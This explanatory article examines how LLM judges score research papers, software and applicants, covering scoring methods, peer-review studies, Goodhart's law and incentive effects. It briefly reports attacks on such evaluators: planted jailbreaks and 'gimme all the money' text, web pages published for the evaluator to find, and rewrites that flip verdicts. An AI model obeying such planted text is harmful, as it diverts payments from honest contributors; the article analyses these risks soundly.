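# How AI Systems That Score People's Contributions Go Wrong

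## What an AI contribution evaluator is and how it arrives at a score

A contribution evaluator is a system that gives a person, paper or project a score, or a share of the credit, for what it contributed. It does not have to use AI. The article *ImpactEvaluators over Ceramic data* describes Bitcoin's block reward as probably the oldest and simplest example, in which a fixed rule pays out according to a measurement. Fixed rules work well for contributions that are easy to count, but a research paper or a year of software maintenance has to be read. Organisations have begun to use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do that reading. An LLM asked to score one item, or to choose the better of two, is called an LLM judge.

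In peer review, the AAAI-26 conference attached an AI review to every main-track submission. In open-source funding, a round described in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* approved $350,000 for allocation through Deep Funding, which combines AI predictions with human judgements. Employers use AI to screen and rank job applicants. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that LLMs marked nationwide school-leaving essays with agreement comparable to that of human panels.

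### Four steps from evidence to payment

A white paper, Protocol Labs' *Generalized Impact Evaluators* (2023), set out a general design for paying people after the fact for what they achieved: measure the work, evaluate it, reward it. With an LLM judge it helps to split the middle stage in two, because forming a judgement and putting a number on it can go wrong separately. That makes four steps:

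1. Gathering evidence. The evaluator takes in the submission and sometimes code history, download counts or citations. Some evaluators also perform retrieval, which means searching for and reading outside pages before judging. Anything the evaluator can read about a contribution is a visible signal. Work that left no visible signal cannot earn anything.
2. Judging. The LLM judge reads the evidence against its instructions, which often include a rubric, a written description of what earns each mark.
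3. Turning judgements into scores. The output may be a mark out of 10, or a set of weights calculated from many separate verdicts.
4. Turning scores into money, places or rank. A funder might split a pot in proportion to the scores, a conference might accept everything above a threshold, and an employer might interview the top ten.

### Absolute scoring

In absolute scoring, the judge sees one item at a time and returns a number on a fixed scale. This takes only one model call per item, but the scores tend to cluster. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rated 232 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR from 1 to 10 after reading only their titles and abstracts. Human scores covered the whole scale, but 97% of the model's scores fell between 6 and 8,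 and 87 papers tied for its highest score. With the acceptance threshold set at 6, the model rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below it.

It ordered the papers better than those decisions suggest. The rank correlation between its scores and the reviewers' was 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Much of the problem was where its scores fell on the scale. Using a stronger model does not remove the ties. A GPT-5 judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used only about 20 distinct values and gave pairs of chatbot answers identical scores 67% of the time.

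Scores also depend on how the scoring instructions are presented. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept the answers fixed and changed only the rest of the prompt. They listed the rubric from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, shuffled it, or replaced the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals. They ran five judge models on four collections of chatbot answers, with the models' randomness setting at zero, and counted how often a score changed.

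On one of the collections, reversing the rubric changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of the much smaller Qwen3-8B's. Using letter grades changed 18% of GPT-4o's scores, and using Roman numerals changed 17%. Adding a model answer labelled as worth 5 points had the largest effect on GPT-4o, changing about 46% of its scores. Most of these shifts were small. With the reversed rubric, they averaged about 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale.

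Some of these changes can improve scoring. GPT-4o agreed slightly more with human markers when the rubric ran downwards, and including a full-mark model answer generally improved accuracy. But someone choosing between "1 to 5" and "5 to 1" is unlikely to realise that the choice can affect who gets paid. Li and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 and found that the larger models' scores changed less. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) still found that an option's position within the rubric shifted scores across six judges, and that the order of the criteria also affected scores.

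### Pairwise comparison and Bradley–Terry weights

The alternative is to show the judge two items and ask which is better. People find this easier too. Gasquez (2025) points out in *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals* that a juror can say "I prefer A over B" far more easily than work out that A should get 30% and B 20%, let alone for thousands of items.

A pile of such choices still has to become one set of weights. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also underlies chess-style ratings. It gives each item a positive weight *w* and assumes that

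P(A beats B) = *w*(A) / (*w*(A) + *w*(B))

A computer then finds the weights that would make the observed results most probable. Suppose a judge compares each pair of three software libraries, A, B and C, 15 times. A beats B 10 times, B beats C 10 times, and A beats C 12 times. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, because under them A should beat B in 4/6 of comparisons, B should beat C in 2/3, and A should beat C in 4/5. Only the ratios matter, so dividing each weight by the total of 7 gives shares of 57.1%, 28.6% and 14.3%. A pot of $10,000 would be split into $5,714, $2,857 and $1,429.

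*From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 7,158 ICLR papers and produced a usable ranking by comparing under 2% of the about 25.6 million possible pairs. The papers it ranked high enough to accept went on to average 20 citations, compared with 11.4 for papers chosen by absolute AI ratings, most of which were 6 or 7.

Huang and Zhou found that the choice of cut-off could explain at least part of pairwise comparison's apparent advantage. They scored all 11,513 rated ICLR 2025 submissions with both absolute scoring and pairwise comparison, then moved each method's cut-off so that it rejected the same share of papers as the human scores did. Absolute scoring then agreed with the reviewers slightly better than pairwise comparison did, with about a quarter of the calls to the model. Agreement was poor for both methods, at 0.11 for absolute scoring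 and 0.08 for pairwise comparison, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is compatible with the earlier result because Huang and Zhou compared the methods against reviewers' scores, not citations.

Forcing a choice between two answers also causes problems. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took the losing answer from pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote it to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering. This flipped the verdict in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases under absolute scoring. Absolute scoring may be steadier partly because a scale that gives most answers the same few marks registers fewer changes of any kind. Pairwise judges also pick winners when there is little difference between the answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's absolute scores for two sets of answers differed by 0.19 points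 out of 10 on average, yet the model still picked winners in pairwise comparisons, and often picked a different one when asked again.

Judges can also make inconsistent choices, picking A over B, B over C and C over A, a problem that *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls pervasive. If a judge did this every time, the Bradley–Terry model would give each item a score of one third, and nobody could tell from those scores that the judge's choices were contradictory.

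The formula's weights are also a problem for setting payments, because they measure how consistently the judge picks one item over another, not how much more the item is worth. If A is slightly better than B and the judge notices every time, A wins 15 out of 15 comparisons and the fitted ratio between their weights grows without limit. A conference that needs only a rough order can tolerate this. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes using the weights only to find borderline papers that deserve another human reviewer. A funder needs to know how much more one item is worth than another, so jurors in Deep Funding also state a multiplier from 1 to 1,024, as *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) describes.

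### True value and its proxies

A score should track a contribution's true value, meaning what it was really worth. Almost nobody can observe this. Knowing what a software library was worth, for example, requires knowing what its users would have done without it. The benefits may take years to arrive, several people usually produced them together, and reasonable people disagree about which benefits count. Gasquez says that mechanisms for dividing funds have no objective truth to aim at. The phrase "ground truth" can also mislead, since the "ground-truth weights" in the funding contest discussed in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* come from jurors' pairwise votes.

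Researchers test evaluators against a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for true value. The most common proxy is human ratings, which are noisy. Huang and Zhou calculated that only about a third of the variation in single reviewers' scores at ICLR 2025 came from differences between the papers. Averaging the scores of each paper's four or so reviewers raises this to two thirds, and even then a perfect evaluator could reach a correlation of only about 0.82 with the average. The AI's absolute ratings reached 0.20 on the full set of submissions, while one human reviewer compared with the others reached 0.45. Ratings in spoken language tests are also noisy, and *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) puts the reliability of a single rater at 0.37. Averaging reduces random disagreement but not a prejudice that all the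 raters share, so an evaluator that copies the prejudice will test well.

Citations reflect the judgement of a whole field, but they take years to accumulate. They miss work that people use without citing, which includes most software maintenance and teaching, and they partly depend on how visible the author already was. Citation data can also be missing. Only 126 of the 232 papers in Huang and Zhou's sample had usable data, and these tended to be papers that had already spread.

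Acceptance decisions are easy to collect, but they reduce a paper to yes or no and depend on how many places a venue has and partly on luck. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 in which a second committee accepted only 48% of the papers that the first had accepted. An accuracy figure can also make an evaluator look better than it is. About 60% of the ICLR 2025 submissions had average scores below the cutoff, so a program that rejected everything would have been right about 60% of the time. None of the AI methods that Huang and Zhou ran on the full set was more accurate than that.

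Which evaluator looks best can depend on the proxy used to judge it. Huang and Zhou ranked five scoring methods separately by their agreement with reviewers, citations and decisions, and got three different orders. A method that scored papers in groups of five agreed rather weakly with the reviewers (0.24) but tracked citations better than any other AI method (0.38). Reviewers' scores tracked citations better than that (0.57).

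### An invented example

In this invented example, three people contributed to a software project, and we know the true value of each contribution. A funder has $10,000 to divide among the three people. An AI evaluator marks each person out of 10, and the funder pays in proportion to the marks, which add up to 18.

| Contributor | Deserved | Score | Paid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet maintainer | $5,000 (50%) | 4 | $2,222 | −$2,778 |
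| Author of an unconventional design | $3,000 (30%) | 5 | $2,778 | −$222 |
| Well-known speaker | $2,000 (20%) | 9 | $5,000 | +$3,000 |

Marks of 10, 6 and 4 would have paid everyone correctly. The error could have entered at any of the four steps.

The error may have come from the evidence. The maintainer's work is spread across hundreds of small code changes, while a web search for the speaker turns up talks, interviews and profiles. Someone may even have published pages for the evaluator to find.

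Even with complete evidence, the judging could have failed. The LLM judge may have given the speaker a higher score because of their name and employer, which are authority signals, meaning visible signs of status rather than content. The judge could also have marked down a design unlike anything common in its training data. This would be training-data bias, a tendency that comes from what a model's training data contained or left out. Or the speaker may have scored higher by describing the work better. A presentation-only edit changes the description without changing the work.

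Suppose instead that the judge ranked the contributors correctly but gave them close marks of 8, 7 and 7. The payments would be $3,636, $3,182 and $3,182, and the maintainer would still get over a quarter less than the work deserved. Even a small change to one person's mark affects the others' payments, because the shares must add up to 100%. If reordering the rubric raised the designer's mark from 5 to 6, with the other marks as in the table, the designer would gain $380, of which $117 would come from the maintainer.

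The payment rule can magnify these effects. If the only prize went to the top scorer, the speaker would get the whole $10,000. If the top two scorers won places on a paid team, the speaker and the designer would get them, and the person who contributed most would get nothing.

Researchers cannot tell from the payments alone which step failed. To find out, they hold the contribution fixed, vary one thing, such as the name, the wording or the web pages, and see whether the score changes. This works even when nobody knows the contribution's true value.

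### Three views

Some people would let AI do the scoring, because human ratings are noisy and reviewers are short of time. Others oppose using an AI's scores to decide what people are paid. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected in September 2025 that people would respond by planting jailbreaks (text meant to make a model drop its instructions) and "gimme all the money" wherever they could, as ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reports. Buterin also conceived Deep Funding, which takes a third approach in which AI proposes the scores and people test them with spot checks (human judgements on a sample of the items). Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) describes this as a way to scale human judgement. Much of the disagreement is about questions that experiments can answer: whether an evaluator inherits bias from its training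 data, whether it favours people who are already well known or marks down unconventional research, and how much someone can raise a score by rewriting the submission or changing what the evaluator finds online.

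## The case for letting AI score contributions

The argument for AI scoring starts with the weaknesses of human scorers, who are in short supply, often disagree with each other, and give extra credit to famous names. An AI evaluator could have many faults and still do better. Almost all the evidence comes from peer review, because conferences keep detailed records and have sometimes repeated the same decision to see whether the outcome changed.

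### The human baseline

ICLR 2026 received 19,814 submissions, which needed about 80,000 reviews, according to *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI-26 recruited more than 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. Journals also struggle to find reviewers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) mentions a medical editor who had to ask up to 45 people to get enough reviews for a paper.

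The reviewers who do take part often reach different verdicts. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes an experiment in which the chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS conference randomly divided their reviewers into two committees and sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both. The committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026). A paper that one committee accepted had only a 50.6% chance of being accepted by the other.

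NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that one set of committees accepted 206 papers, the other accepted 195, and they disagreed on 23.0% of the 882. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Careful reading by several experts therefore led to only about a third less disagreement than chance.

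Adding human reviewers makes decisions only slightly more consistent. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites one estimate that going from two reviewers to five makes decisions only 3% more reproducible, and another that going from two to four lowers disagreement between committees by 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points. A conference that already needs 80,000 reviews is unlikely to get twice as many.

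Reviewers also favour famous authors and institutions. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a web search conference in which each paper went to two reviewers who could see who had written it and two who could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a recommendation to accept by 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for top universities and 2.10 for top companies. If a paper had a 25% chance of a favourable recommendation with the names hidden, revealing a famous author would raise it to about 35%, and revealing a top company would raise it to about 41%. The estimate for female authors was 0.78, but it was not statistically significant.

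ICLR began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) analyzed 5,027 submissions and found that the most prestigious authors' scores fell after the change. Hiding names is an easy remedy for prestige bias where it is possible, but it is hard to do for an open-source maintainer whose whole record is public.

### Paid experts against Claude

Most comparisons test AI against unpaid reviewers in a hurry. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) looked for better human reviews. They used every eligible manuscript sent to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on researchers' drafts before journal submission. Their sample had 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026, because ten manuscripts had two reviews.

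rapidPeer asks its reviewers to read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages, and tells them that good work may lead to another paid review. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, first with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, then with a purpose-written prompt and web search, which it used an average of 12.4 times per review. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared each AI review with the human one, overall and in up to seven areas such as methods, weaknesses and sources, and rated both from 0 to 10. Each comparison ran twice, with the order of the reviews swapped, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

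The reviews that Claude wrote with web search won 132 of the 134 overall comparisons with human reviews. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) explains that neither side won the other two because GPT-5.5's choice changed when the order of the reviews changed. 新智元's Chinese-language report *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026) gives average ratings of 8.7 for Claude and 6.0 for the experts. Claude won at least 92% of comparisons in every area. The gap was widest on figures and tables, where Claude averaged 7.57 and the experts 2.95, and on sources, where Claude averaged 9.55 and the experts 4.73. Much of the lead on sources came from web search, without which Claude won only 62% of those comparisons.

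Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs of reviews each, without knowing that an AI had written one review in every pair. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review almost every time, so its 87% agreement with the editors restates that result, though 新智元 emphasizes that it is higher than the editors' 80% agreement with each other.

King and Worthington then checked the reviews for false statements about the manuscripts. They split the human reviews and the reviews Claude wrote without tools into separate claims. A model compared each claim with the manuscript and marked it wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it. It marked human claims wrong in 152 of 956 assessments (15.9%) and Claude's in 57 of 1,039 (5.5%). It found at least one error in 64.2% of the human reviews and 37.1% of Claude's. People rechecked 90 of the model's verdicts and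 disagreed with three; all three had wrongly counted against Claude. When Claude had web search, none of the 651 identifiable references it cited was invented.

An AI judge that picks AI reviews every time invites suspicion, so King and Worthington tested several other explanations for the result:

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reviews were longer | Kept only the 44 pairs of similar length | AI won all 44 |
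| GPT-5.5 likes AI prose | Had Claude rewrite all the human reviews in an AI style | Human reviews still won none, and their average rating went from 5.93 to 5.87 |
| Weak human reviews lowered the average | Took the top-rated 40% of human reviews and the 28 closest pairs | Human reviews won none |
| Claude had seen the published papers in training | Compared its no-tools ratings on manuscripts from 2022 or earlier with those from 2025–26 | 8.2 and 8.1 |
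| The judge had not read the manuscripts | Gave GPT-5.5 the full text | AI won at least 132 of 134 |
| The result depended on one pair of models | Had Claude and GPT both write and judge reviews, in 416 comparisons | AI won over 90%, whichever model judged |

These checks make a simple artefact unlikely. The human evidence is thinner. It consists of 30 judgements on ten pairs of reviews, made by editors who had not read the manuscripts. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) also objects that the papers were almost all quantitative, that an LLM drew up the areas of comparison, and that the editors may not have known the subjects. Erz still accepts that LLMs are excellent at reviewing papers.

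The bigger difficulty for anyone who wants AI to score contributions is that King and Worthington did not test whether Claude could rank the manuscripts. rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard. A long list of accurate criticisms helps an author, but a funder has to decide how much each criticism should count against the work. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, takes the study as good evidence for using AI to improve papers, but would still leave the decision about what to publish to an accountable editor.

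Conditions were also easier than they would be with money at stake. The manuscripts were anonymous, so Claude could not favour famous names. Their authors wrote for human readers and had nothing to gain by impressing a model. *Position*, a paper for the ICML 2026 conference that opposes AI-written reviews, reports that having an LLM rewrite a paper can raise its AI scores significantly.

King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers, and they say extending the result beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences would take more evidence. They also disclosed their role in creating and running rapidPeer, but the result does not favor it, since its reviewers lost every decided comparison.

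### 22,977 reviews in a day

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, in the autumn of 2025. Biswas and colleagues built a system that examined each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance). It used a code interpreter to check calculations and web search to find related work, then criticised and revised its draft review. The system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than 24 hours, for less than $1 each.

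Every AI review was labelled as one and appeared alongside at least two human reviews. The organisers did not let the AI give scores or recommend acceptance, so AAAI-26 shows that AI can read submissions on this scale, but it did not test whether AI can choose among them.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each about one human or AI review, on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. They led by 0.67 on identifying technical errors, by 0.61 on raising points the respondent had not considered, and by 0.48 on thoroughness. They did worse by 0.38 on overemphasising minor issues, by 0.22 on making technical errors of their own, and by 0.11 on giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions.

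Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

Participation was voluntary and everyone knew which reviews came from an AI, so enthusiasm or hostility towards AI could have affected the answers. Authors were also more favourable than committee members. The complaint about minor issues matters most for scoring, because an evaluator that cannot tell a fatal flaw from a small one will give the wrong mark even if everything in its review is true.

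### Other comparisons with human reviewers

King and Worthington cite two smaller studies from 2026 that reached opposite conclusions. For 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which came from an AI, and rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The first study compared the reviews' content and the second compared editors' ratings, so both results could be right. Neither study tested whether an AI could pick the better manuscripts.

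In a larger study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 specialist scientists spent 469 hours judging each of 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. According to a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, GPT-5.2's reviews were at least as good as the top-rated human's on 48.6% of the papers.

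This seems to conflict with the low error rate that King and Worthington found for Claude. However, the two studies used different models and counted errors differently. King and Worthington counted only statements that the manuscript itself contradicted, while a scientist in the field can also reject a criticism because it reflects a misunderstanding of the subject. The scientists also compared AI with the best reviewer of each paper rather than a typical one.

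There is less evidence on ratings, but some of it favours AI. *Just Ask the Model* had GPT-5 Pro rate 60 working papers in economics and social science. The model's ranking of their overall quality agreed with individual human evaluators at least as well as those evaluators agreed with each other. Huang and Zhou's earlier AI ratings fell well short of a human reviewer's, but they came from a much weaker model that read only titles and abstracts.

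*When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (The Cat Anomaly, 2026) reports that Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tested eight models from different companies on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Together, the models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as a panel of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. Many conferences assign about that many reviewers to a paper, and this result is probably the best direct support for AI scoring. However, the eight models together did not mention 33–47% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers found.

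### Does an AI give the same score twice?

Supporters of AI scoring often say that it is at least consistent. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested this in October 2026 by having several models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for just over 30%.

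Requiring ten identical scores is a demanding test. If each run independently had a 94.5% chance of producing a paper's usual score, all ten would match for only about 57% of papers. Depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, which is closer agreement than two human reviewers would usually reach.

A one-point difference matters more when papers' scores are close together. Most AI ratings fall within a narrow band, so a small change in scores can change the order. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini rate 11,513 papers three times each. A paper's scores typically varied by only about 0.23 of a point from run to run, but the reliability of a single rating was 0.417, where 1 means perfect repeatability and anything below 0.5 counts as poor.

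Repeatability doesn't require skill, since an evaluator that gave every paper a 6 would be perfectly repeatable. It can also disappear when the supplier updates the model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) traces how verdicts on the same papers shift between versions of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models. A funder that changed versions halfway through a round would judge its applicants by two different standards.

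### Inflated ratings

AI evaluators are often generous. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) gave six OpenAI models 137 anonymised manuscripts from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, along with the conference's guidelines for reviewers. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted nearly two-thirds. The conference accepted under 25% of its submissions. That comparison is fair only if the 137 manuscripts were typical of those submissions. Verma's team also did not tell the models how many papers to accept.

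More guidance does not always fix the problem. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to be critical and gave it an example paper for each possible score, chosen because all its human reviewers had agreed on that score. The model then rated 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. Its ratings were close to the human ratings for the stronger papers but still too high for the weaker ones.

Reviewers who use AI to help write their reviews may already have affected real decisions by giving generous ratings. Zhu and colleagues cite *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), which found that reviewers had used AI assistance in at least 15.8% of the ICLR reviews it examined. Those reviews gave scores about 0.14 higher than human reviews of the same papers, and they raised a paper's probability of acceptance by 3.1%.

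### Averaging and recalibration

Defenders of AI scoring can reply that random variation and generosity are both easy to correct. A conference can reduce the variation by averaging several reviews of each paper, and at AAAI-26 prices ten reviews would cost less than $10. It can correct for generosity by accepting the top quarter of papers by score, however high the scores are.

Huang and Zhou tried both remedies with GPT-4o-mini on 230 papers. Averaging two runs raised the correlation with human scores from 0.396 to 0.460, and a third run added nothing. With the acceptance threshold fixed at 6, agreement with the human decisions stayed barely above chance, at 0.046, no matter how many runs they averaged. Moving the threshold so that the model rejected the same share of papers as the humans raised agreement to 0.288 with one run and 0.349 with two. Most of the improvement came from the new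 threshold, which required no extra calls to the model. On the full set of submissions, agreement was still poor after the same adjustment.

Averaging cannot remove a mistake that the model makes every time. Using models from different companies should help if they make different mistakes, but *Position* reports that AI reviewers agree with each other too much. Wei and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked nine AI systems to make the final decision on each paper. All nine went against the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Some of those conference decisions were surely wrong, given how often NeurIPS committees disagreed with each other. But agreement among nine AI systems is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent reviewers.

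Recalibration is harder when the scores decide how much each person is paid, because the distances between scores then matter as well as their order. A funder could ask people to score a sample of contributions and then stretch the AI's scores to match. This works only if the AI detected the differences between contributions, because those it scored the same stay tied. Stretching also magnifies random variation in the scores.

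## The case against paying people by an AI's score

Opponents of paying people by an AI's score think that people will work differently once the score decides who gets money. A funder who averages or recalibrates the scores assumes that people will go on working as before. But payment gives them a reason to raise the score itself, and the easiest way to do that may have little to do with the work. An evaluator could therefore pass every accuracy test and still fail after the first payment, because the people in the tests had nothing to gain from a high score.

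### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern in data tends to break down once someone uses it to steer events. Campbell's law, which may be older, applies the same idea to social statistics: the more decisions depend on them, the more people corrupt them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which a proxy diverges from its goal, each of which could affect a contribution score.

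- **Regressional.** Every inexact score contains some error, and anyone who picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors. The top application out of 500 probably owes part of its place to a judge that happened to overrate it.
- **Extremal.** A relationship that holds for ordinary cases can break down for extreme ones. A developer who makes 40 code changes a month has probably done more than one who makes 10, but an account that makes 10,000 is probably running a script.
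- **Causal.** The proxy and the goal may rise together only because something else drives both. Careful maintainers tend to write detailed release notes. If a funder makes everyone write detailed release notes, scores will rise and the software will stay as it was.
- **Adversarial.** People with aims of their own learn what the score rewards and supply it, as when they flooded a software registry with junk packages to earn tokens from tea.xyz, a scheme for rewarding open-source projects.

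Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for cases where the reward itself creates the problem. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

Regressional error occurs even if nobody knows the score exists, so it is a reason to read scores cautiously whether or not people are paid by them. The objection to paying people by score is mainly about what they do in response.

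### What a high score implies

Suppose each contribution has a true value V, and the evaluator's score is V plus an error N. The errors are independent of the values and average zero, and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the mean value is m, the expected value of a contribution that scored u is

m + (u − m) × var(V) / (var(V) + var(N))

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in value. With a mean of 5 and equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a score of 8 implies an expected value of 6.5. On average, half of the three points above the mean were luck.

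A funder who pays in proportion to raw scores will therefore overpay the top scorers. If one contributor scores 8 and another scores 5, the first gets $6,154 of a $10,000 pot. If the funder instead split the pot in proportion to expected values of 6.5 and 5, the first would get $5,652.

Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect "cannot be avoided", while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four mechanisms to beat. Both are right, because a funder who knows the two variances can correct the average overpayment but cannot tell which high scorers were lucky. The funder can also still rank people by score. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the 2017 post in which Garrabrant first listed the four mechanisms, points out that the highest score is still the best pick when regressional error is the only problem.

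That advice holds only if the errors are equally large for everyone. Suppose true values average 5, and the evaluator's errors have the same variance as the true values for conventional work but three times that variance for unconventional work, which is harder to judge. An unconventional project that scores 8 then has an expected value of 5.75, while a conventional one that scores 7 has an expected value of 6.

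How the errors are distributed matters even more. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do only mild damage. But if very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large true values, then among the top scorers a higher score is associated with a lower true value.

In an invented example, a funder scores 1,000 applications out of 100. Their true values average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the evaluator's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 2.5. Ten applicants of average merit have found a trick that adds 30 points to their scores. The correlation between score and true value across all 1,000 applications is still about 0.79, which would look excellent in a validation study. But almost all of the ten highest-scoring applications will be ones that used the trick, and their average true value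 is 50. Without the trick, the top ten would have had an average true value of about 62.

### Where the effort goes

Selection takes the contributions as given, but payment also changes what people do next. Economists have studied this for decades as the multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the test measured. The paper mentions a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

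In their model, a person divides effort among several tasks, the employer sees only imperfect signals of that effort, and pay depends on those signals. The person puts each additional hour wherever it earns the most.

Suppose a contributor has ten hours. An hour of real work adds 1 to both the true value of the work and the score. An hour of display, such as presentation-only edits and self-promotion, adds 3 to the score and nothing to the value.

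| Hours of display | True value | Score | Pay at $10 a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | $100 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | $200 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | $300 |

Someone who cares only about money will spend all ten hours on display. Cutting the rate to $1 a point doesn't change that, because display still earns three times as much per hour. Before payment began, nobody bothered with display, so the score exactly equalled the true value and no accuracy test done then could have revealed the problem.

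When the total payout is fixed, it is hard for anyone to keep doing real work if the others switch to display. If ten such contributors share $10,000 and all do real work, each gets $1,000. If all ten switch to display, each still gets $1,000, but the funder gets nothing of value. If only nine switch, the one who keeps doing real work gets $357.

Most people who maintain software or write papers care about more than money, so the effect of paying them by score depends on how much each point is worth. Suppose a contributor would value an hour of real work at $20 even if it were unpaid, and that the hour earns one point while an hour of display earns three. At $5 a point, real work is worth $25 an hour and display $15, so the contributor keeps doing real work. Above $10 a point, display is worth more. At $15 a point, for example, it is worth $45 and real work $35. Small rewards could therefore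 be harmless even if large ones do serious damage, and a pilot with small prizes would reveal little about a programme that pays people's salaries.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out how strongly to reward a task that the employer can measure when it competes with one that nobody can measure. If the measurement is exact, the best rate of pay is

B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra hour of the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and d is how many hours of the unmeasured task each extra measured hour displaces. If an hour of measured work is worth $50 and displaces half an hour of unmeasured work worth $80 an hour, the best rate is $10. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives minus $30, and the employer would do better to offer no reward. Measurement error lowers the best rate further if the worker dislikes risk. If one task makes the other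 easier, d is negative and the reward should go up.

In the extreme case, the best contract is a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building job whose value falls to zero if the contractor neglects something unmeasurable, such as attention to detail. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the contractor to put all their effort into speed. The proof assumes that the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee and will divide that work between tasks as the client wishes. Maintainers who worked unpaid for years meet the first condition, but someone who registers an account on the day a funding round opens may not.

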